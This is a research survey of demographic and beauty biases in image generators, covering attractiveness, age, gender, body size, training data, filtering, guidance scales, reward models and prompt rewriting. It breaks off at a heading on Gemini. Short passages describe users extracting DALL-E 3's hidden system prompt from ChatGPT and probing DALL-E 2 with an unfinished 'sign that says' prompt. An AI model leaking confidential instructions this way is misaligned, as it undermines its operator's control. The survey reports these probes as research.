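People tend to assume that attractive strangers are kind and clever, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, tested whether Stable Diffusion makes the same association. They generated 26,400 faces with versions 2.1 and 3.5 Medium from prompts such as "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman". Other prompts replaced "trustworthy" with "intelligent", "sociable", "happy" or the opposite of one of these four words, or left out the adjective.

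For each group, they also generated "attractive" and "unattractive" people. They then used embeddings to measure which of these the other faces resembled more:

*L* = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces

A positive *L* means that a set of faces is closer to the attractive ones. *L* was positive for the four positive traits and negative for their opposites, for men and women of all three races tested. Only the result for sociable Asian men was not statistically significant. The pattern appeared with both CLIP embeddings and ArcFace, a system designed to recognise individual faces.

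Doh and colleagues measured how closely the faces resembled the model's representation of an attractive person and did not ask people to rate the faces. Alvero and colleagues later ran their three programs on the same images, and all three clearly separated the "attractive" faces from the "unattractive" ones.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 also beautified women when the prompt contained no adjective. On the CLIP measure, version 2.1's faces for such prompts leaned towards "unattractive". In version 3.5, women's faces moved closer to "attractive", but men's did not. For prompts with "unhappy", version 2.1 mostly drew frowns and downturned mouths, while version 3.5 also made people look older and less groomed, and left the women without make-up.

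These beauty norms can distort the demographic counts in other audits. In the no-adjective images, the labelling program DeepFace recognised 99.6% of version 2.1's men but only 51.1% of its women. For version 3.5, it recognised all of the men and 76.5% of the women. It recognised only about one in ten "unhappy" women from either version. Gupta and Brown's counts are therefore more likely to have missed some women, though probably fewer than these figures suggest, because Doh and colleagues had cropped out hair and clothing.

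### Age and skin

The people in Stable Diffusion's images also became younger between the two versions that Doh and colleagues tested. Other researchers have found a youthful default in several products. A University of Toronto team led by Delaney Thibodeau asked Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion for full-body portraits of "a female" and "a male", according to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*. None of the 120 images showed a woman over 40 or a bald man, and more than 90% of the people had blemish-free skin.

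Generators may draw even older people with few wrinkles. In *What does an AI-generated "cancer survivor" look like?*, some generated survivors had grey hair but smooth skin. Coders judged 51% of the 80 survivors to be between 18 and 39, although cancer mostly affects older people. The word "survivor" mattered, since only 19% of generated "cancer patients" looked that young.

*Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, a study of Stable Diffusion, found mostly middle-aged adults, unlike tests that found mostly people in their twenties. As in those tests, older people were largely missing, except in its pictures of poverty.

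Generated women look younger than generated men even in the same job. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty et al., 2026) gave four open-weight generators pairs of prompts for a realistic photograph of someone working as, for example, a chef. The prompts in each pair differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and both images started from the same random noise, so only the gender word could cause a difference between them. Across 20 occupations, women looked younger on average in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator. The average gap ranged from 1.8 years in one generator to 9.1 in another. In three of the four generators, the gap was wider in better-paid jobs, so women drawn as lawyers, doctors and executives looked especially young compared with the men.

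### Who smiles and who works?

Luhang Sun and colleagues' *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2024) found that DALL-E 2 tended to draw women smiling, with their heads tilted down, according to Chakraborty and colleagues' summary. OpenAI has since replaced DALL-E 2 several times, but researchers have found similar differences in later systems.

Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) collected portraits from DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL in March and April 2025 for *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*. The women in these images smiled more intensely than the men and tilted their heads further to the side. Their faces also filled less of the picture, a pattern that earlier researchers had found in photographs and paintings and named "face-ism".

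The size of these differences depended on the product. Every person from DALL-E 3 smiled and almost nobody from Midjourney did, so Weinmann and colleagues had to measure the curve of the lips instead of counting smiles. The prompt also matters. Unlike in the plain portraits, many of DALL-E 3's people did not smile in the images examined in *The Digital Mirror* (2025). That study covered 602 images of people from DALL-E 3 and another generator, Ideogram, and found that 72.9% of the women smiled but only 29.5% of the men.

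How often people smile at strangers or cameras also varies between countries, but a generator could give everyone the same smile. Weinmann and colleagues named no country in their prompts, so their results cannot show whether generators do this.

Chakraborty and colleagues looked beyond faces. They had an AI model describe each picture without mentioning gender, then turned the descriptions into a list of features to check in every image. In all four generators, men more often did the job while women posed, stood idle or looked at the camera. The men held the hose, the mop or the gavel. They also wore watches and glasses that were not in the prompt.

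This difference in activity appeared only when the prompt named an occupation. In plain portraits, both men and women posed. The difference tended to be larger in jobs with fewer women, so a user who asks for a woman firefighter to counter a stereotype may get an image of a woman who isn't fighting a fire.

### Body size and disability

Fat people rarely appear unless a user asks for them. *The thinness of GenAI* examined 649 images from nine free models and found no fat or disabled people in images whose prompts did not request a larger body. When the prompt did request one, the images contained more mistakes and fewer positive facial expressions.

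Medical images allow a firmer comparison, because researchers know roughly who has each disease. In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, twelve raters assessed 9,060 generated patients with 29 diseases. The four generators showed too many people of normal weight compared with real patients.

Image generators show larger bodies more often in unflattering contexts. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) found that up to 50% of the people generated from prompts about terrorists and communists looked overweight, compared with none of the people described as Democrats. An auditor who counted only the overall share of overweight people would miss this association.

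When a prompt mentions disability without specifying a type, image generators often show a person with a mobility impairment. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, asked Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3 for "a person with a disability", a person with a mobility impairment, a blind person and a deaf person. They compared 100 images for each prompt using CLIP and found that images from the general prompt were most similar to those of mobility impairment, especially in Stable Diffusion XL. CLIP also responds to backgrounds and colours, so the similarity may not come entirely from wheelchairs, but Tian and colleagues cite earlier studies in which generators mostly showed disabled people as wheelchair users.

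Raters found that negative descriptions of people's looks tended to produce more sexualised images in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which also tested positive and neutral descriptions. The raters were sixty women and non-binary people, who judged 1,200 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, a model trained on images that its developer considered safe for work. Overall, the images matched negative descriptions about as well as positive ones, so the models did not simply leave out unfashionable features such as a wide nose.

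### Don't advertisements already do this?

Many of the patterns in generated images are older than image generators. Advertisers and photographers, for example, have long chosen attractive people. Weinmann and colleagues cite research showing that women smiled more than men in a century of yearbook photographs and tilted their heads more in paintings from the 14th century onwards. Balestri cites a 2024 study in which image searches for people in general returned mostly younger people with light skin. Mental health experts interviewed for Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) compared the current loss of body diversity on screens with the fashion magazines of the early 2000s.

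Alvero and colleagues' data support part of this objection. The size of the attractiveness gap depends heavily on which photographs one chooses for comparison:

| Photographs | Gap with the SCUT program | Gap with the MEBeauty program |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Face Database (standardised portraits) | +1.98 | +1.08 |
| FairFace (large general collection) | +1.37 | +1.13 |
| SCUT collection | +0.48 | +0.18 |
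| MEBeauty collection | +0.06 | +0.02 |

On the audit's measures of attractiveness, generated faces scored well above standardised portraits, below professional fashion models, and about the same as the MEBeauty photographs, which researchers had gathered to study facial beauty. The audit included no stock photographs or advertisements, so it doesn't show whether generated people are more attractive than those in a stock library.

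The objection doesn't explain the racial gap as easily. The programs measured a larger difference between white and Black faces in generated images than in photographs, although a sample of advertisements might also have shown a larger difference.

How an image is used also matters, because an advertiser who hires a model has decided to pay for that person's looks, while a teacher who asks a generator for a pharmacist to illustrate a worksheet gets an idealised face without asking for one. Such faces may also affect how people judge real people. In Alvero and colleagues' hiring experiment, people rated real job candidates lower after seeing very attractive generated ones.

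Learning from photographs may not be enough to produce faces this attractive. Faces from StyleGAN2, an older image generator, scored only moderately higher than those in FFHQ, a curated collection of face photographs, by 0.45 standard deviations with the SCUT program and 0.39 with MEBeauty. Faces from the 27 newer systems scored 1.25 and 0.87 standard deviations higher than the same photographs. FFHQ does not represent the training data of current systems, so their larger lead could come from different training pictures, from later filtering and preference tuning, or from both.

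## Where do these defaults come from?

A generator's defaults can come from its training pictures and their captions, from filters, from the settings that control sampling, or from later tuning to match people's preferences. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change only one of these. Researchers have run most of these experiments on Stable Diffusion and other open models. For commercial products such as Gemini, outsiders can usually say only which explanations are plausible.

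### Who is in the training pictures?

Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from part of LAION-5B, a public list of 5.86 billion web images and their captions. The captions come from alt text, the short descriptions that website owners attach to images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label almost 200 million people in an older, smaller LAION collection. The software classed 42% of them as men and 35% as women. It classed about 28% as white, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. It couldn't assign a race to more than half of the people, so white people were a majority of those it could label.

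Men outnumber women in this collection by much less than they do in Stable Diffusion's pictures of workers, so the numbers of men and women alone can't explain the generator's defaults. Who appears with which words also matters. In pictures with crime-related captions, for example, Middle Eastern people were about three times as common as in the collection as a whole, while white people were 22% less common.

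Girrbach and colleagues tested how well such pairings predict what a generator produces. For a large set of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in the training pictures whose captions used each word. They then generated 100 images per category with each of two early versions of Stable Diffusion. In a straight-line fit, the share of women in the training pictures explained 63% to 64% of the variation in the share of women in the generated images. This is good evidence that the training data shapes gender defaults. The results for race were inconclusive, because too few of the pictures captioned with these words showed people who weren't white.

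### What captions leave out

Caption writers often mention a person's gender when they think readers would otherwise assume the wrong one. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports that captions stated the person's gender for 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics. Across 62 occupations, captions tended to state women's gender more often in jobs where fewer of the pictures showed women.

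Suppose that 100 pictures of mechanics show 20 women and 80 men. At the rates above, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men have captions that don't give a gender. Women are then 20% of the mechanics but only about 10% of those with gender-neutral captions. A user who types "a mechanic" is writing the kind of caption that usually goes with a picture of a man. A generator trained on many pictures of female mechanics may therefore still rarely show one unless the user adds the word "female".

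The same may be true of race in captions, although there is less evidence for it. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that captions may not mention that a person is white because whiteness is an unmarked category.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion interpret prompts with CLIP. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) found that CLIP matches the plain label "person" more readily with white and male faces. According to Balestri, they also found in related work that generators guided by CLIP could lighten a Black person's skin in a starting picture when the prompt named a national identity.

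A later test suggests that this is a difference of degree. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared how well white faces matched "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person". "A photo of a person" was the better match for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces in three collections. In two of the collections, it was the better match significantly less often for other groups.

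CLIP also associates some jobs with gender. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by its developers, reports that in pictures of members of Congress, the model attached the labels "executive" and "doctor" disproportionately to men, even though everyone pictured held the same office.

All these tests measure how CLIP matches words with finished pictures. Stable Diffusion uses only the part of CLIP that processes text, so the tests make it plausible that CLIP influences Stable Diffusion's default person, but they don't show how much. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate CLIP's influence from that of LAION's pictures because OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data.

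### Removing explicit images

Filtering training data can change who appears in a model's images, even if nobody designed the filter to consider gender. Before training DALL-E 2, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. It preferred discarding harmless images to missing explicit ones. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's content rules.

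OpenAI tested the filter's effect by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. The filter also reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%.

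OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may have been biased. It didn't test how much each contributed.

The change in word counts alone looks too small to explain the change in images of CEOs. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up 48% of their combined uses afterward. The filter may have removed far more pictures of women from some categories than from others, or training and sampling may have amplified a modest change.

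OpenAI countered the effect by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight during training. In its example, half the pictures in a collection show cats and half show dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting every dog picture twice restores the balance.

The real data had no such neat categories, so OpenAI calculated the weights automatically:

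1. It drew equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered collections.
2. It trained a classifier to guess which collection each picture came from. The classifier was deliberately simple, so that it would learn broad kinds of pictures and not copy the filter's exact decisions.
3. It gave each remaining picture *x* a weight based on the classifier's estimate:

weight = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*)

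4. It trained the filtered model further, multiplying each picture's effect on training by its weight.

For example, if the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. Filtering has made that kind of picture four times rarer, so each remaining example counts four times.

After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts OpenAI had examined. The method undoes only the change that the filter caused, so it would bring back a majority of male CEOs if the original data had one.

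Filters on finished pictures can also affect groups unevenly. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), women made up 35% of the people in the test pictures but about 52% of the people in the pictures that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged as unsafe. The checker flagged only 36 of 4,614 pictures, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

### How guidance can turn a majority into a monopoly

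The way a generator samples images can change who appears in them, even when the training data stays the same. Most text-to-image diffusion models use classifier-free guidance. At each step, the model makes two predictions of the noise to remove, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt. The software multiplies the difference between them by a number *w*, the guidance scale, and adds the result to the empty-prompt prediction. A *w* of 1 gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and higher values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes.

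In theory, this pushes the probability of an image *x* for a prompt *c* towards a value proportional to:

p(*x* | *c*)^*w* · p(*x*)^(1−*w*)

Suppose a model with no guidance makes 70% of doctors men, and an empty prompt produces equal numbers of men and women. For simplicity, treat all pictures of men as equally likely, and all pictures of women likewise. With *w* = 2, the formula gives men 0.7² × 0.5⁻¹ = 0.98 and women 0.3² × 0.5⁻¹ = 0.18. Dividing each by the total gives 84% men and 16% women. With *w* = 7.5, a common setting, the split becomes 99.8% and 0.2%.

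The result also depends on what the model produces for an empty prompt:

| Men for an empty prompt | Men among doctors, *w* = 1 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 58% | 7% |

If the prompt and the empty prompt produce the same split of men and women, guidance doesn't change it. If the empty prompt produces an even larger majority of men, guidance increases the share of women among the doctors, because women are then more common among doctors than among the people the model generates by default.

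Image generators only approximate this formula. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that neither of two common sampling methods produces the distribution the formula describes. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that the software combines the two distributions while the images are still noisy. Adding noise to two distributions and then multiplying them gives a different result from multiplying them first and then adding noise.

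A rough check against Gupta and Brown's audit, which used a guidance scale of 7.5 for all four versions of Stable Diffusion, suggests that the toy calculation exaggerates the effect. In 16 of the audit's 80 combinations of job and version, between 40% and 60% of the people were men. If the empty prompt gives an even split, the formula produces such results only when the unguided split is within about 1.4 percentage points of even, and it would be surprising if a fifth of the combinations fell in such a narrow band. Each figure averages five phrasings, which could hide more extreme results, but the share of men typically varied between phrasings by only 10 to 13 points (one standard deviation).

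Direct tests do show that guidance changes who appears. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, separated the total bias into two parts:

total bias = guidance bias + model bias

Model bias is the gap between a chosen target and the model's output at a reference guidance scale. Guidance bias is the further change when a user picks a different scale. In FLUX.2, a recent open-weight generator, bias grew as guidance increased. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had corrected for bias drifted from its target when the scale changed.

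Kim and colleagues then adjusted the empty prompt to suit each user prompt, which made the mix of people vary less across guidance scales. This result links the drift to the comparison between the two predictions. They also found less amplification when the prompt and the empty prompt had similar imbalances, as expected from the table above.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, found that changing other sampling settings, such as the number of steps and the amount of fresh noise, could also reduce or amplify bias, even when the trained model stayed the same. An audit at one setting may therefore not describe what users see at another. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses this problem for the guidance scale.

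### Whose taste?

Developers also choose training images by how good they look, often using a scoring program called an aesthetic predictor. Developers trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected with the best-known one, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor.

Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's origins through code, documentation and a video that search engines don't index. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher who founded the non-profit LAION, built the predictor on his own. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language site for photography competitions, whose members had scored one another's work. Most of the rest were AI-generated pictures, and 50 enthusiasts supplied 87% of the ratings for those. Schuhmann said he gave the collections equal weight because of his "subjective taste".

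Taylor and colleagues then examined the captions of about 1.2 billion images that the predictor had scored. Images whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to score at least 6.5 out of 10, a common threshold for high quality. Images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than chance to reach it. The high-scoring set had 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay" or "gays", and none with "nonbinary".

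This aesthetic filter raises the share of women, whereas OpenAI's explicit-image filter lowered it. Taylor and colleagues link this increase to the male gaze, a Western art tradition of depicting women to please male viewers. OpenAI's suggestion about sexualised pictures is compatible with this explanation, since both filters might respond to the same habit of photographing women to be looked at.

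The audit shows what the predictor selects, but Taylor and colleagues didn't train one generator with the filter and another without it, so the filter's effect on generated people is only plausible. Captions are also an imperfect guide to who is pictured. Images whose captions mentioned African or Asian people were more likely to pass the filter than those whose captions mentioned Europeans. This could reflect a bias in the predictor, or just that people often don't mention whiteness in captions.

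In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real people and ran four scoring programs on the results. Two of them, LAION's predictor and PickScore, scored the unaltered photographs higher than both the lightened and the darkened versions. Changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered their scores by a similar amount, so the two programs were probably responding to the editing more than to the skin tone.

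Xu also found that AI-generated test images can mislead an auditor. LAION's predictor strongly favoured darker skin on generated faces, but on real photographs it favoured lighter skin, and that preference was less than a sixth as strong. These results are evidence against a simple preference for light skin in that predictor. They are weaker evidence about race, since changing skin lightness leaves a person's hair and features the same.

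### Tuning towards what people like

Reward models are programs that estimate how good an image is or how well it matches its prompt. Many are trained on people's choices between generated images. Developers use them to filter data, pick the best of several images, or tune a generator.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how optimising an image for a reward model's score changes the person it shows. They searched for random starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise to raise the score, without altering the generator or the prompt. With the reward model ImageReward, 76.1% of the people who didn't look white at the start looked white at the end. With another, HPS, the figure was 89.2%. People who looked white at the start overwhelmingly stayed that way.

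When Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the score instead, people who weren't white mostly stayed that way, which points to the reward models as a cause. If these starting points were unusual and any adjustment returned the generator to its normal output, lowering the score would probably have changed these people too.

The same audit found that reward models score images partly by how well people fit occupational stereotypes. Faces scored higher when their gender matched that of most US workers in the job. Optimising for PickScore also increased the rate of sexualised images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

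Reward models may also help explain why generated people are so attractive. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Of the two real faces in each set, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher. They did so even when asked about image quality, and more strongly when asked about aesthetic preference.

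Mannering and colleagues then edited 40 features of 100 faces, one at a time. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of five reward models trained on human preferences. The exception was ImageReward, whose raters had received instructions about accuracy, fidelity and harmlessness rather than personal taste.

Finally, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to score higher on one of these reward models. Over three rounds of training, its faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. In a separate test, they gave another generator, PixArt-α, the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward model's score. The average attractiveness score rose from 0.15 to 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1, despite the prompt.

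These experiments show that preference tuning can produce the youthful, attractive default found in audits, but not that it did so in any particular commercial product. Companies have a reason to tune this way, because popular leaderboards rank generators by which images users prefer. In a simulated leaderboard based on the participants' rankings, a group of attractive AI-generated faces scored 124 points higher than less attractive real photographs.

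Tuning doesn't always shift gender in the same direction. Mannering and colleagues found that tuned models produced more women, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found that more than 39% of the women in their images looked like men after optimisation with ImageReward. Differences in tuning could therefore help explain why Gemini's default person was usually a woman and GPT Image's was usually a man, but Balestri tested both products from the outside and couldn't check this.

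### Do generators exaggerate their training data?

Audits usually measure amplification against the workforce, but the term can also mean that a generator is more skewed than its own training data. Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification in this second sense. For each of 62 occupations, they compared the percentage of women in Stable Diffusion's images, *G*, with the percentage in a sample of training pictures whose captions named the job, *T*:

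amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

In one example, women make up 25% of engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated images. The share of women is therefore 25 points from an even split in the training pictures and 40 points in the generated images, an amplification of 15 percentage points. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, amplification averaged 12.57 points across the occupations and four prompts.

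They argued that this comparison is misleading because training captions differ from test prompts. Captions often give a person's gender and describe the setting, whereas the prompts do neither. Among engineers whose captions don't mention gender, only 10% are women, the same as in the generated images. When the team chose training pictures with captions more like the prompts, most of the amplification disappeared:

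| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those without explicit gender | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Worded like the prompt, without explicit gender | 4.35 |
| The original captions, also used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions state the gender to show. When the team used only captions that don't state a gender as prompts, amplification was 2.05 points. Amplification also varied with the prompt's wording. After both corrections, it was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" a worker but 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" one.

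Seshadri and colleagues explain much of the gap, but users still see it. People type short prompts such as "an engineer" and get images with fewer women than the training pictures of engineers contain. The generator may be faithfully copying the pictures with plain captions, but those pictures are more skewed than the rest.

Roos and colleagues agree that claiming a model amplifies bias requires a baseline in its training data. They point out that Bianchi and colleagues' comparison with real workers can't show whether Stable Diffusion amplified its data's biases or only repeated them. But they argue that earlier studies, including Seshadri and colleagues', treated bias as a fixed property of a model and didn't examine how sampling affects it. Some of the remaining amplification could come from guidance, and changing the guidance setting could increase or reduce it.

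Girrbach and colleagues' correlation doesn't settle whether generators exaggerate the gender imbalances in their training data, either. It shows that the data largely determines which jobs lean towards men or women, but if a generator doubled every occupation's distance from an even split, a straight line would still predict its output perfectly.

### What new releases can't reveal

Comparing one release with the next rarely identifies the cause of a change. Gupta and Brown held the prompts, guidance scale, number of steps and random seeds constant across four versions of Stable Diffusion, so those settings can't explain why the share of men rose and then fell. The cause could have been new data, different captions, another text encoder or later tuning.

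Alvero and colleagues note that it is similarly hard to explain why their programs gave newer generators lower attractiveness scores. Releases differ in training data, filtering, preference tuning and architecture all at once. Developers also disclose less than they used to. According to Taylor and colleagues, Stability AI says only that the training data of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is varied and includes synthetic data and filtered public data. Synthetic pictures could pass an older generator's defaults on to a newer one, but nobody outside the company can check how many of those pictures show people. To isolate a cause, a developer would have to train two versions that differ in only one respect, as OpenAI did with GLIDE.

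## How do developers' instructions change who appears?

Developers can change who appears in a generator's images without retraining it. They can add words to the user's prompt, or have a language model rewrite it under written instructions. OpenAI has done this since 2022. The method is quick, but it works only if the software can detect which prompts leave a person's appearance open. Otherwise, the words that vary the appearance of a set of doctors will also make a group of 18th-century politicians historically inaccurate.

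### The sign that said "BLACK"

In July 2022, OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI wrote that the images would reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

That figure measures what users noticed, and OpenAI gave no baseline for it. If "12 times more likely" compares percentages of users, at most 8.3% said so before the change, because twelve times any larger share would exceed 100%. The share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. Neither increase would show that the mix of people in the images matched the world's population.

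OpenAI didn't explain how the change worked, but users soon found out. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that when Richard Zhang of Adobe Research typed the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says", DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign that read "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE".

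The trick works because the prompt ends where the sign's text should begin. If software appends "black", DALL-E 2 receives "a person holding a sign that says black", and the extra word affects both the sign and the person. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that these systems rarely draw readable text unless it is in the prompt, so coincidence is unlikely.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the method to New Scientist. When a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and a gender "with weights based on the world's population". With those weights, about half of the firefighters in its images would be women and more than half would be Asian. It was unclear from the signs whether DALL-E 2 came close to these proportions, since people tend to share only striking results. The magazine asked for access to run its own tests, and OpenAI declined.

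Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute criticised the secrecy of the change, which left the public to guess how developers had dealt with bias. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the technique a "sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without changing the culture behind its training data.

### The rules behind DALL-E 3

With DALL-E 3, OpenAI stopped adding single words to prompts and began having ChatGPT rewrite them in full. OpenAI confirmed in the system card that the rewriting removes public figures' names, describes branded objects in generic terms and gives people specific attributes.

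OpenAI tuned the rewriting after an early trial in which the people in users' images were mostly white, young and female. The card shows a row of pictures for "A portrait of a veterinarian" from before the tuning and a more varied row from after it. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of DALL-E 3, most of the people depicted were men, perhaps because test prompts such as "a doctor" differ from what trial users typed.

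OpenAI also tried sending ChatGPT's rewritten prompt through a second language model. It scored each combination on how well the rewriting matched the behaviour it wanted:

| ChatGPT's instructions | Second rewriting step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | 60.8 |
| Tuned (released version) | None | 64.0 |
| Untuned | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 |
| Untuned | GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Tuned | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
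| Tuned | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Tuning the instructions alone improved the score by 3.2 points, about a fifth of the improvement from the best combination. OpenAI released DALL-E 3 with this weaker correction, citing speed, performance and user experience.

The card also shows that one added word can change parts of an image it doesn't describe. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed the park as well as the man. In a concert scene, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist, whose race wasn't stated, look Asian too, but describing the guitarist as African didn't make the violinist look African. A request for a palace of tiny potato kings produced an image with a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled white woman among the potatoes.

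OpenAI didn't publish the instructions, but users got ChatGPT to repeat them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed one version and noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. Language models can invent such text, but ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts, which suggests it was real.

In that version, ChatGPT had to explicitly state each person's "DESCENT" and "GENDER". Its choices should be "grounded in reality"; for example, "all of a given OCCUPATION should ..." It could use "various" and "diverse" only for groups of more than three people. It was also supposed to leave memes and fictional characters' origins unchanged and keep the rewritten descriptions out of its replies.

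*How ChatGPT has Been Prompted to Respect Safety, Fairness, and Copyright* (Conitzer and Leben, 2024) reproduces a later version of the instructions, which Leben extracted in December 2023. This version required every descent to have "EQUAL probability" and gave six examples: Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. The list includes white people twice, as "Caucasian" and "White", and omits East Asian people. A model that picked evenly from those six labels would make a third of the people it depicted white. The same rule also required choices to be grounded in reality, which is hard to reconcile with equal shares.

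A rewritten prompt from OpenAI's programming interface fits these instructions closely. In a January 2024 thread on the company's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a developer described asking for an image of a happy child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The rewrite made Kate Caucasian and gave her four friends: two boys, one Hispanic and one Black, and two girls, one South Asian and one Middle-Eastern. It used five of the six example labels and no others. It also removed Kate's name and added that she "shall remain anonymous".

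The developer wanted OpenAI to disclose the practice so that customers could decide whether to accept it. Others in the thread defended the rewriting as better than none, since an image model would otherwise draw white people.

OpenAI removed the rule from ChatGPT around the same time. Conitzer and Leben found it gone in January 2024, about a month after Leben had extracted it, and noticed the effect in pictures of basketball players and scientists. They couldn't say why OpenAI had dropped it.

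### From "a group of pedestrians" to a picture

Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, use a hypothetical prompt to explain how rewriting can add diversity:

1. The user types "a group of pedestrians".
2. A language model expands this into a longer description that includes the phrase "a diverse group of pedestrians" and details of the street.
3. The image model receives only the longer description and draws the pedestrians from it.

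The added word "diverse" narrows the image model's options but doesn't specify who the pedestrians are, so the model still determines each face.

Baum and Villasenor's tests of DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024 show that the word "diverse" in a prompt can have only a weak effect. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten prompt began with a diverse group of elegantly dressed people in front of a mansion. Slightly fewer than half of the 20 images showed some variety in skin tone, and few of the people looked Asian. When they asked for just "rich people", the rewritten prompt didn't mention diversity and the images showed little of it.

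The results were worst for prompts that asked for one person. All 20 images of "a successful person" showed someone who appeared to be a young white man in Western business clothes. The rewritten prompts specified the tailored suit and the office with a skyline view, but the image model added the gender, age and ethnicity. This would be expected after OpenAI removed the rule requiring a stated descent and gender for each person.

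Users, such as newsroom editors, can write more exact instructions. In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave DALL-E 3 a list of attributes and a number of images for each, such as equal numbers of men and women. Their software subtracted one from the matching count after each image and barred DALL-E 3 from choosing an attribute again once its count reached zero. The method produced equal numbers by race and by gender.

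Changing one attribute also changed others. When Bonna and colleagues asked for a balance of races, gender balance improved but the range of skin tones shrank. DALL-E 3 struggled to draw the palest skin whichever of their instructions it was given. Without the counts, it sometimes illustrated a career success in two panels. For a headline about a school janitor who became a superintendent, it drew the janitor as Black and the superintendent as white.

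### Gemini's soldiers and founders

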